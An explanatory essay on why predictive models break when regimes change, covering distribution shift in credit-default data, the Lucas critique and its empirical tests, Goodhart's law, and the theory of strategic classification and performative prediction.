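# Why learned models fail when adversaries and regimes change

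## What can change after a model is trained

A learned model is a formula or program that a computer has fitted to records of past cases to make predictions. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to identify patients at risk of sepsis, central banks to forecast inflation, and security companies to recognise malicious software. Each model applies patterns from past cases to later ones. This works while the data-generating process, the mix of nature, institutions and people's choices that produces the data, stays roughly the same. A regime is a period of such stability. When a regime ends, a model can fail even if its code and training were sound, sometimes with no visible sign.

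The world may change independently of the model. People may change their behaviour because of the model or a policy based on it. An opponent may also deliberately try to make the model err. These causes need different remedies, but they can look the same in the data.

### Learning from past loans

Take a lender that wants to predict default. For every loan it made in 2013 it has a list of features, x (income, debts, credit score and so on), and an outcome, y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. Training means searching a family of functions for one, f, whose outputs lie close to the recorded outcomes. A flexible function can simply memorise the records, so the lender holds out a random fifth of the loans, trains on the rest, and then computes the average error on the held-out loans:

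$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here n is the number of held-out loans and ℓ measures the error on each, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The lender wants to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over all the loans that the same process could produce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together let the held-out score estimate this expected error. The held-out loans must have played no part in training, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

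The score applies only to the regime the data came from, because it requires one fixed distribution. Suppose f relies on borrowers in one town having repaid unusually well in 2013. The held-out loans also date from 2013 and show the same pattern, so relying on it raises f's score. The score does not measure how well f would predict repayment in 2016, and adding more held-out loans from 2013 would not change that.

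A test on later loans is more informative. In *TabReD* (2024), a study of benchmarks for data in tables, the ranking of model types changed when the test data came from a later period instead of a random split. But borrowers can respond to the model, and even a later test set does not show how they would. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed test set does not respond to the model.

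### The forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data behind a model and the data it meets in use. The usual classification starts from two ways of writing the joint probability of features and outcomes:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

For the lender, P(x) is the mix of applicants, P(y) is the overall default rate, and P(y|x), which f estimates, is the chance that an applicant with given features defaults. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines the three standard forms by what changes and what stays fixed.

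In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, the lender might start advertising to students and get more applicants with short credit histories. An applicant with given features is as risky as before, but f may predict poorly for the new applicants because its training data included few people like them.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. More borrowers default, but the defaulters have the same spread of incomes and debts as earlier defaulters. The chance of default for a given applicant moves too, by Bayes' rule. If the default rate goes from π to π′, everybody's odds of default are multiplied by the same factor:

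$$\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) does not. For example, when layoffs hit a well-paid industry, the same people apply for loans, but a high income from that industry is no longer a sign that a borrower is likely to repay. As a result, f ranks some risky borrowers among the safest.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans that the American online lender LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. Under pure label shift, that rise would multiply every borrower's odds of default by about 1.64. A borrower with a 10% risk would then have a risk of about 15%, and the ranking of borrowers by risk would stay the same.

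The results come close to this pattern. The researchers measured ranking by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random repayer (0.5 is guessing). On the 2016 loans, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.66 for the three types of model, no worse than on held-out loans from 2013. Models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers hardly any better. However, the predicted probabilities missed the observed default rates by seven to eight percentage points on average. Adding one constant to every score, on the log-odds scale, cut the error to three points or less. This correction helps diagnose the error, but lenders could not have used it when granting those loans, because the constant came from the 2016 outcomes.

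Few shifts are likely to be this clean. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too simple for common tasks, and analyses a form that combines them. Over longer periods, the ranking can suffer too. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) analysed 1.35 million loans in chronological order. A model frozen at the end of 2009 had an average AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years, against 0.661 for one retrained every year on the latest three years of loans. Recalibrating the frozen model every year, which adjusts its probabilities but not its ranking, did not improve the AUC. Some of the gap may come from the amount of training data rather than shift, since the frozen model had only two and a half years of early loans to learn from.

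### Three causes behind the same figures

These forms of shift are defined without reference to their causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes shifts caused by outside events from shifts caused by the model's own use. In its account, either kind can alter P(x) or P(y|x).

Outside change is change that the lender's model does not cause, such as a recession, a new law or an ageing population. If the change lasts, it is a structural break, and if it moves the average level of a series, such as the default rate, it is a location shift.

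Adaptation is a change in behaviour in response to a model or a policy based on it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) describes loan applicants who spend money or effort altering their applications to fit the bank's rule. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), changing a feature that causes the outcome can improve the outcome itself, whereas changing a feature that is only correlated with it breaks the link the model relied on. For example, paying off a debt may make an applicant a safer borrower, but moving the debt to an account the lender cannot see does not.

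A model can affect borrowers even when they aren't trying to game it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which raises the payments and so causes the default. This is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome or behaviour it predicts. In this case, the model looks accurate because the borrower defaults as predicted.

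Outside change and adaptation usually arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Let θ be the model in use, D(θ) the data that people produce in response to it, P_t the data from the outside process, and α_t the share of data that comes from the outside process. Retraining on the latest data provably keeps up if the outside process drifts slowly and people's response is not too strong, but it may fail if the outside process changes abruptly. A lender sees only the mixture of the two kinds of data and cannot work out α_t from its loan records.

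An adversary is an agent who gains when the model errs and acts to make it err. A fraud ring that borrows under stolen identities and does not intend to repay makes money only when the lender misjudges it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) formally distinguishes the adversarial setting, where each agent wants the opposite of their true label, from the standard strategic setting, where everyone wants the same label (here, approval). A creditworthy borrower who polishes an application therefore pushes the lender towards the right decision.

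Treating every applicant as an adversary lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained an image classifier to withstand any attack within set limits. It classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained classifier. The model loses accuracy because it is trained to block attacks that nobody has a motive to make. That reason applies generally, though the figures are for images and may not carry over to loans.

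The causes can look alike. Suppose loans that the model scores at a 10% risk of default begin to default at a rate of 15%.

- A recession may have multiplied every borrower's odds of default by about 1.6.
- Half of the group may be applicants with a true risk of 20% who have learned to present their debts so as to score 10%.
- One borrower in eighteen may be a fraudster who will never repay, while the rest are as safe as ever.

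The average is 15% in each case. After a recession, the lender can raise all its probabilities and set its prices to match. If applicants are gaming the form, the same correction overcharges the honest half and undercharges the others. Retraining may only shift the model's weight to another feature that applicants then learn to fake. Checking the debts would help, as would a strategy-robust rule, a decision rule trained to account for how people will respond to it. A higher interest rate is useless against the fraud ring, because the ring does not intend to pay interest. That lender needs identity checks, and perhaps a fallback such as sending doubtful cases to a human examiner until the checks are in place.

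The lender has to look beyond scores and default rates to choose between these responses. Borrowers who never make a first payment point to fraud. A rise in defaults at lenders with quite different models points to the economy. Shoeibi and colleagues had no such information, and they leave open what caused the rise in their data. The public dataset keeps only loans whose outcome was settled and omits the length of each loan. The 2016 loans in it may therefore be unrepresentative, and part of the rise from 15.6% to 23.3% may come from how the dataset was put together.

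### Forecasting and policy use

A forecast estimates what will happen if things carry on as they are, but choosing a policy requires estimating what will happen if someone acts differently. As long as the regime lasts, a lender can use past loans to forecast what share of next quarter's loans will default under its present terms. Estimating what would happen if it doubled the credit limit is harder, because the new limit itself changes the data-generating process.

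Regions with more storks may have more births. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) uses this old example to show that a model can predict birth rates well from storks and still lead to absurd policy in a country that wants more children. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use two decisions to show when a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, since the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it.

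Y(1) is the outcome if the decision-maker acts, and Y(0) is the outcome if not. The doctor needs to know $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X]$, the average difference between the two for people with features X. A model of past outcomes instead estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, which mixes outcomes from whatever decisions people made at the time. A lender never observes both outcomes for the same borrower, and it observes neither for applicants it turned away.

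A model can predict accurately after deployment even when its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds treatment from the people it would help most. They die sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC rises. Conversely, if doctors treat the patients at highest risk and the treatment works, those patients do better than predicted and the AUC falls, even though the policy is a success.

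Economists have argued over this for decades. In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) defends prediction as a proper aim of economics but acknowledges that the Lucas critique is a serious objection. The critique holds that relationships estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Lee and Zrnic's theoretical result on retraining holds for any lender that meets their conditions, but it does not establish whether any real lender meets them.

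Shoeibi and colleagues tested their method on simulated data by rewriting some of the 2016 outcomes according to a rule, which created known changes in P(y|x), and looking for those changes with the same tools. The tools clearly detected only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, and only with one of the three types of model. The researchers' failure to find concept shift in the real loans is therefore evidence against a large shift, but only weak evidence against a small one. A simulation also cannot show what kind of change will occur in practice.

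Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of using a model. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a program's recommendations on how to help jobseekers, which no test of accuracy would have revealed. Such findings may not hold in other places or periods, and a short trial gives people little time to learn how to game a system.

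Records of a model in use cover real stakes and real opponents. When outside researchers checked Epic's widely used sepsis detection model, it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. It is much harder to identify causes from such records. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk scores for defendants awaiting trial in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but Liu and colleagues warn that the scores' effect is difficult to separate from that of wider reforms in prosecution.

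## The Lucas critique and the evidence for it

By the early 1970s, economists had statistical models of whole economies that forecast well a few quarters ahead. They also used these models to compare policies, by simulating the economy under each one. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that good forecasts are no evidence that such simulations are right. The models had the form

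$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t (such as output, prices and unemployment), x_t contains the policy settings and other outside influences, and ε_t is a random shock. The coefficients θ are fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an adviser puts the planned values of x into F, keeps θ unchanged, and computes the path of y.

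Lucas objected to leaving θ as it is. F summarises what households spend, what firms invest and what sellers produce, and all of these depend on expectations. Someone who thinks a tax cut will last spends more of it than someone who thinks it will end next year. People form such expectations partly from how the government usually behaves. Lucas therefore wrote policy as a rule with its own parameters, λ, and let θ depend on them:

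$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

The term η_t is random variation in policy. A new rule changes both the policy settings and the coefficients that govern how everyone responds to them. Data from a single regime contain only one value of λ, so they give only one value of θ(λ), however many observations there are.

The error can be large. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax changes on investment as if firms took every change to be permanent. But governments use the credit to fight recessions, so firms expect it to end and hurry to buy before it does. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, its arrival raises the capital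 stock that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He thought a model in which firms adjust more slowly would give a somewhat smaller ratio.

### The Phillips curve

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The large models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that it could not, because only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment.

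A simplified example shows how the regression goes wrong. Suppose that unemployment U follows

$$U = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where π is inflation and π^e is the inflation people expect, all in percent. For decades inflation has wobbled around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. The data then obey U = 6 − 0.5π. A regression of unemployment on inflation finds exactly this line, and the line passes any test on held-out years from the same decades. It predicts that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%.

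If the central bank raises inflation to 6% without warning, unemployment does fall to 3% at first. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The slope of the regression is still right, but its intercept, which is really 5 + 0.5π^e, has risen from 6 to 8. If people expect last year's inflation to continue, the gain lasts one year, and going back to 2% inflation brings a year of 7% unemployment. A neural network trained on the same decades would have no better basis for its prediction, since expected inflation never varied in its training data.

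Lucas's own version explains why surprise inflation has any effect, and there the slope can move as well. Each seller sees the price in one market but not the general price level. When that price rises, the seller cannot tell whether demand for this particular good has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are going up, which is not. Let τ² be the variance of relative prices between markets, and σ² the variance of the general price level around its expected value. Output then departs from its trend by

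$$\beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(p - p^e)$$

where p is the logarithm of the general price level, p^e is its expected value, and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise in their relative price. If the two variances are equal, the response is half of β. If a government makes inflation erratic in pursuit of lower unemployment, so that σ² becomes three times τ², sellers put more of any price rise down to general inflation and the response falls to a quarter of β.

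Economists had tried to test Friedman and Phelps's claim by simulating permanently higher inflation in the large models, and every simulation implied a lasting trade-off. Lucas showed that these tests could not determine whether the claim was true. If a share ρ of this quarter's inflation tends to carry over into the next, a regression that includes past inflation gives a "long-run" trade-off proportional to 1 − ρ, even in a model economy with no true long-run trade-off.

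Lucas did not dispute the models' short-term forecasts. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often and adjusted the intercept after a run of errors in one direction, which let the models follow slow drift in θ. But he warned against assuming that coefficients always drift slowly. For example, an income tax surcharge announced as temporary immediately raises the share of after-tax income that people spend, because they do not cut their spending in proportion to a brief loss of income.

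Lucas thought that responses to policy are sometimes predictable. If a government announces a new rule and people understand it, an economist who knows how they form expectations can work out the new coefficients. But if policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern gradually and unevenly, and he saw no way to forecast what they would do in the meantime.

### Goodhart's law

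The British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had proposed a related rule in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. A popular later version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb about indicators and does not specify a mechanism. If a central bank caps one measure of the money supply, banks can move business into accounts outside that measure, and the measure's link with inflation weakens. Successful control can also remove a correlation without anybody adapting. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees however hard the furnace has to work, so the data show no correlation between the furnace's output and the room's temperature, even though the furnace heats the room.

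The Lucas critique concerns one mechanism, in which people change their decisions because they expect a different policy. It applies even if nobody targets or manipulates an indicator. In the Phillips-curve example, people only learn to forecast inflation correctly. Because the mechanism is explicit, it suggests a remedy, modeling those expectations.

### Models with policy-invariant parameters

The remedy is a structural model, which is built from people's aims, beliefs and constraints. Its parameters describe features such as willingness to save or the cost of changing prices, which should stay the same when policy changes. Economists call such parameters policy-invariant, or "deep". A reduced-form model describes observed relationships without representing the choices behind them.

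Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, set out the standard case in three equations, given here without their random terms:

$$y_{t+1} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_t[x_{t+1}], \qquad x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = \lambda\gamma\, x_t$$

Suppose people choose y according to the value they expect a policy variable x to take, and γ measures how strongly they respond. If policy follows a rule in which x depends on its past value with coefficient λ, a regression of y on past x estimates the product λγ. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the regression coefficient is 0.4. When the government switches to a rule with λ = 0.2, the correct coefficient falls to 0.1, but the reduced-form model fitted under the old rule still uses 0.4. A structural modeller estimates γ and λ separately and multiplies γ by the new λ.

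This works only if γ is invariant. In the working paper *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999), Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, point out two ways in which a supposedly deep parameter can move with policy. The model may misdescribe people's aims and constraints, or how they form expectations. Either mistake affects the estimate of γ, and the size of the mistake can differ between regimes. Deep parameters can also change for reasons unrelated to policy. Lucas gave technological change as an example.

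Marcellino and Salmon also question whether decision rules must change when policy does. They argue that fully rational people would have known from the start that governments change policy, and would have allowed for it in their original rules. They add that people may prefer robust rules, of the kind control engineers use, which perform acceptably under many policies instead of being the best response to one. For example, someone who always keeps three months' wages in the bank has no reason to change that habit whenever the central bank changes policy. Marcellino and Salmon acknowledge that their alternative is also only a theory and needs evidence.

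### Tests on money demand

Lucas's argument shows that coefficients can shift with policy. How much they have shifted in practice is an empirical question, and economists have tested it with the idea of super exogeneity. As with the lender's data, the joint distribution of a model's inputs z and outcome y splits into two parts, here each with its own parameters:

$$P(y, z) = P(y \mid z;\, \phi_1)\,P(z;\, \phi_2)$$

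The inputs are super exogenous if the relationship of interest can be learned from the first part alone, and if φ₁ stays the same when a policy change or other event alters φ₂. A policy change then produces only covariate shift. The Lucas critique predicts concept shift too, because people who forecast z will respond differently once the distribution of z changes.

The best-known test is Carlo Favero and David Hendry's 1992 study of the demand for money in Britain. *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* (Farmer, 2002) describes their reasoning. Their equation for money demand included expected inflation. If people had rational expectations, meaning expectations that match the true probabilities, a break in the process behind the money supply should also have caused a break in money demand. Favero and Hendry found a break in the money supply process, but one money-demand equation with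 constant coefficients fitted the whole period. They concluded that people did not have rational expectations.

Ericsson and Irons (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, which collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique.

A test that finds no break is informative only if it would have detected one, and Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, show that a test can easily miss large changes. They simulated 100 observations of two related series and, for the last 25, changed every coefficient drastically while keeping the long-run averages the same. A standard break test with a 1% false-alarm rate detected the change in fewer than 13% of runs. The same test almost always detected a far smaller change that moved the averages. Even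 a change lasting a single period was enough. These tests therefore mainly detect shifts in averages, known as location shifts. A new policy that alters how inflation responds to events, but not average inflation, could change people's behaviour without these tests detecting it.

Hendry and Santos's own test finds periods in which the inputs jumped, then checks whether the outcome also moved in those periods by more than the model predicts. They simulated failures of super exogeneity and measured how often the test detected them. The detection rates for the largest failure were as follows.

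| Shift in the average of the input | 100 observations, last 20 after the shift | 300 observations, last 50 after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 11% | 72% |
| 3 standard deviations | 76% | 100% |
| 4 standard deviations | nearly 100% | 100% |

British money data are at the short end of this range, with about 100 quarters from 1964 to 1989. Hendry and Santos applied the test to these data, using total spending, inflation and an interest rate as the inputs. With a strict threshold for what counts as a jump, they found ten jumps and no sign that money demand had shifted with them. With a looser threshold they found 37, and the test narrowly rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level. They considered this minimal evidence of a failure, and noted that so many jumps left few observations for the test.

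Even if money demand was stable, people may still have been looking ahead. Hendry and Santos suggest that people may have used a robust forecasting device, a simple method that recovers quickly after a location shift, such as expecting next quarter's inflation to equal this quarter's. People who forecast this way need not change their method when the regime changes, so θ does not depend on λ.

Farmer also defends rational expectations, but on different grounds. In many models, including some in which people hold money for its usefulness, more than one path of prices is consistent with rational expectations. In his example, today's price level depends on the money supply and on the price level people expect tomorrow. When only one path is possible, the coefficient linking prices to money contains the parameter of the money supply rule, so a change in the rule must change the coefficient. When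 many paths are possible, that parameter drops out, and rational expectations would predict no such change. Farmer admits that advocates of such models had not convincingly explained why an economy follows one path and not another, and he proposes a rule for how people form beliefs to explain it. He also notes that several economists have criticised super-exogeneity tests as weak in small samples.

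### Backward-looking and forward-looking models

Estrella and Fuhrer tested both the Lucas critique and the proposed remedy. They took small models of the American economy from the research literature and compared the stability of their coefficients between 1966 and 1997. The backward-looking model, a reduced-form one, explained inflation and output by their own past values and past interest rates. Two forward-looking models derived inflation and output from the choices of rational households and firms, who respond to expected future inflation and output. One of these had purely random errors, while the other allowed errors to persist from quarter to quarter, which helped it fit the data.

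The period included October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it set monetary policy. Estrella and Fuhrer estimated an equation for the Fed's interest rate on data up to that point, and its typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points afterwards. They also allowed for breaks in 1982, when the Fed returned to something like its old procedures, and in 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman.

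For each model they compared two fits, one that kept the inflation and output coefficients constant and one that let them change at each break. The table gives p-values, the probability of finding a difference in fit at least as large as theirs if the coefficients had never changed.

| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One break, date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
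| Forward-looking, random errors | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent errors | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

So the models meant to withstand a change of policy were less stable than the backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticized. But that model was not fully stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer tested for a break without specifying its date in advance, they found one in 1983.

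The case against the forward-looking models is also less clear than the smallest p-values suggest. For the version with random errors, the rejection came entirely from the intercepts, which reflect the average levels of inflation and output. Its other coefficients showed no significant change, but the model fitted so badly that a change would have been hard to detect. For the version with persistent errors, the p-value of 0.0015 comes from a formula that is accurate only in large samples, and a simulation suited to the actual sample size gave 0.11.

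Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that the Lucas critique is a warning to test every model for stability before using it to choose policy, whether or not it has a theory of behaviour behind it. They do not conclude that structural modelling is a mistake. Passing such a test shows only that a model was stable through the changes that happened. The backward-looking model may have held up because people did not revise their expectations, or because the changes in policy were too small to matter. Its stability would count against Lucas's mechanism only in the first case. Formal tests for a break in the Fed's behaviour gave mixed results, so the second explanation remains a real possibility.

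These studies also concern whole populations. A single household gains little by working out the central bank's rule, but a fraud ring can gain a lot by working out a lender's. Stable money demand is therefore weak evidence that a model facing such opponents will stay accurate.

### Modest policy changes

Central banks need to forecast the effects of their next decision, and they cannot wait for a model that is valid under every policy. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, argue that a reduced-form model is good enough for many of these decisions. In their theory, policy switches at random between two regimes, and people see what the central bank does but not which regime it is in. They update their beliefs about the regime by Bayes' rule. A policy action has a direct effect, which the reduced-form model captures. It has a further effect, the one Lucas's critique is about,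 if it leads people to think that the regime has changed. An intervention is modest if it is too routine to change people's beliefs about the regime.

To judge this in advance, Leeper and Zha compute how unusual the direct effect would be by historical standards:

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s\,\tilde{\varepsilon}_{T+K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s^2}}$$

T is the present month and K is the forecast horizon in months. ε̃ denotes the planned departures from the usual policy, measured in standard deviations of past departures, and C_s is the effect of a one-unit departure on a variable such as output s months later. The intervention counts as modest if Z is well within two standard deviations of zero.

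Their simulations show that persistence matters more than size. In one, money grows by about 3% a year in the usual regime and 13% in the other. The central bank raises money growth by two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. No single month looks unusual, but people's confidence that they are still in the usual regime falls from 98% to 4%, and this change in beliefs cancels almost all of the gain in output. If the central bank instead delivers the same total stimulus in four months, at eight standard deviations a month, people briefly become almost certain that the regime has changed, but they change their minds back when the stimulus stops. After four years, the effect of their beliefs on output is close to zero. When the two regimes are as similar as those Leeper and Zha estimated from American data, even the four-year stimulus hardly changes beliefs.

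The statistic clearly separates modest from larger policy changes in decisions the Federal Reserve actually faced. In September 1990 its main interest rate was 8.2%. Holding it there for four years would have given a Z of about −7 for output, far outside the modest range. Raising it by three-quarters of a point over the next four months would have given values no larger than 1.5. Although this increase counted as modest, the model put the chance of a recession in 1991 at 53% under it, against 27% under the path the Fed actually followed.

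A forecast can be unreliable even when Z is low. Leeper and Zha note that Z can be misleading when people are already unsure which regime they are in. Their theory also assumes that people learn only from the central bank's actions, so Z does not account for a small change that people recognise as a new rule because the bank has announced it.

Recent research still relies on the same limit. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) develop methods for choosing a path of interest rates when the effects of policy are uncertain. One version assumes that the public keeps expecting the central bank's usual rule even though the bank departs from it every quarter. Citing earlier work, they accept this assumption only for modest interventions over short horizons. They then use the method to choose US interest rates for the eight quarters from the start of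 2006. The resulting policy was much tighter than the Fed's, and following it would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They acknowledge that this makes it less plausible that the public would keep being surprised.

In the other version, the central bank announces the expected path at the start, so people can take it into account. The standard method for choosing a path treats the estimated effects of policy as exact. With the announcement, the recommended path differed in both shape and sign from the one recommended when the bank relied on surprise.

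## Theory of people and opponents who respond to a model

Lucas's households respond to a new policy by changing what they expect. A loan applicant can respond to a lender's model more directly, by changing the data that goes into it. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, a game in which a designer commits to a decision rule and other people then spend money or effort to alter their features and get a better decision.

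Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which an email provider chooses a filter and senders who know the filter rewrite their messages. To choose well, the provider has to work out the senders' best response to each possible filter, then pick the filter with the lowest loss after that response.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied the idea to people who want a favourable decision. The designer publishes a rule f that gives each set of features a +1 (accept) or a −1 (reject). A person with features x then changes them to

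$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,[\,f(x') - c(x, x')\,]$$

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their features only if they can reach acceptance for less than 2. The designer wants f(Δ(x)) to match the correct decision for the person's original features.

For example, suppose that only applicants with a credit score of 50 or more will repay, and that raising a score by one point costs a tenth of what the loan is worth to the applicant. If the lender sets the cutoff at 50, applicants who start between 40 and 50 will raise their scores to get a loan they won't repay. If it sets the cutoff at 60, only those above 50 will find the loan worth the cost of reaching it, so the lender makes no mistakes. But applicants between 50 and 60 now have to pay to raise their scores, even though their original scores already showed that they would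 repay. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a similar example to show that the threat of gaming can impose costs on qualified people.

With many features, finding the best rule can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs that depend on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones, like the price of extra points here. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using simulated responses from the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when gaming was modest and the cost estimates were inaccurate.

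### The response to a linear rule

Many decisions are graded. A credit limit, for instance, may rise steadily with a score. Suppose a person receives β·x′, where β is the list of weights the rule puts on the features, and pays a cost that grows with the square of the change. The person maximises

$$\beta \cdot x' - \frac{c}{2}\,\|x' - x\|^2$$

At the maximum, the gain from a little more gaming equals its cost, so β = c(x* − x), and therefore

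$$x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

People change the features with the largest weights the most. If gaming becomes twice as hard, they do half as much of it. Each person's score rises by ‖β‖²/c, where β is the vector of the model's weights and c measures how hard gaming is.

If c, the difficulty of gaming the score, is the same for everyone, all scores rise equally. The designer can subtract the increase, and the ranking stays correct. When c varies, the designer loses information, because a high score may mean either a good applicant or one who can game the score easily. A field experiment in Kenya estimated how c varies between people.

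### When retraining settles

Designers who do not know these costs usually deploy a model, collect new data and retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles. They distinguish two kinds of model, where D(θ) is again the data that people produce in response to model θ:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z; \theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

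A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest loss once people have responded to it.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. Two equally large groups of borrowers would repay 70% and 30% of the time without a model. The model predicts repayment rates of 50% + θ for the stronger group and 50% − θ for the weaker one. A higher predicted rate brings a cheaper loan, so the stronger group's actual rate rises by θ/4 and the weaker group's falls by the same amount. The stable model has θ ≈ 0.27 and correctly predicts that 77% of the stronger group will repay. The optimal model has θ = 0.4 and predicts 90% for that group, but only 80% repay. Its average squared error is still lower (0.170 against 0.179),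 because it pushes the groups further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. It also lowers the weaker group's repayment rate to 20%, from 23% under the stable model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits a model to existing patterns in a population, from steering, which changes the population to make it easier to predict. Either can produce a low loss after deployment. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a certain statistical sense, however strongly predictions affect outcomes, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

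The main theorem about retraining uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The distance between two datasets is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means the loss has a sharp minimum. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and is unrelated to the rule's weights above.

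Suppose two models differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the models that retraining produces differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

and it then converges to a single stable model. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to that model at least a thousandfold. With the quadratic costs above, changing the weights by d moves every person's features by d/c, so ε = 1/c. The theorem then requires gaming to be expensive enough.

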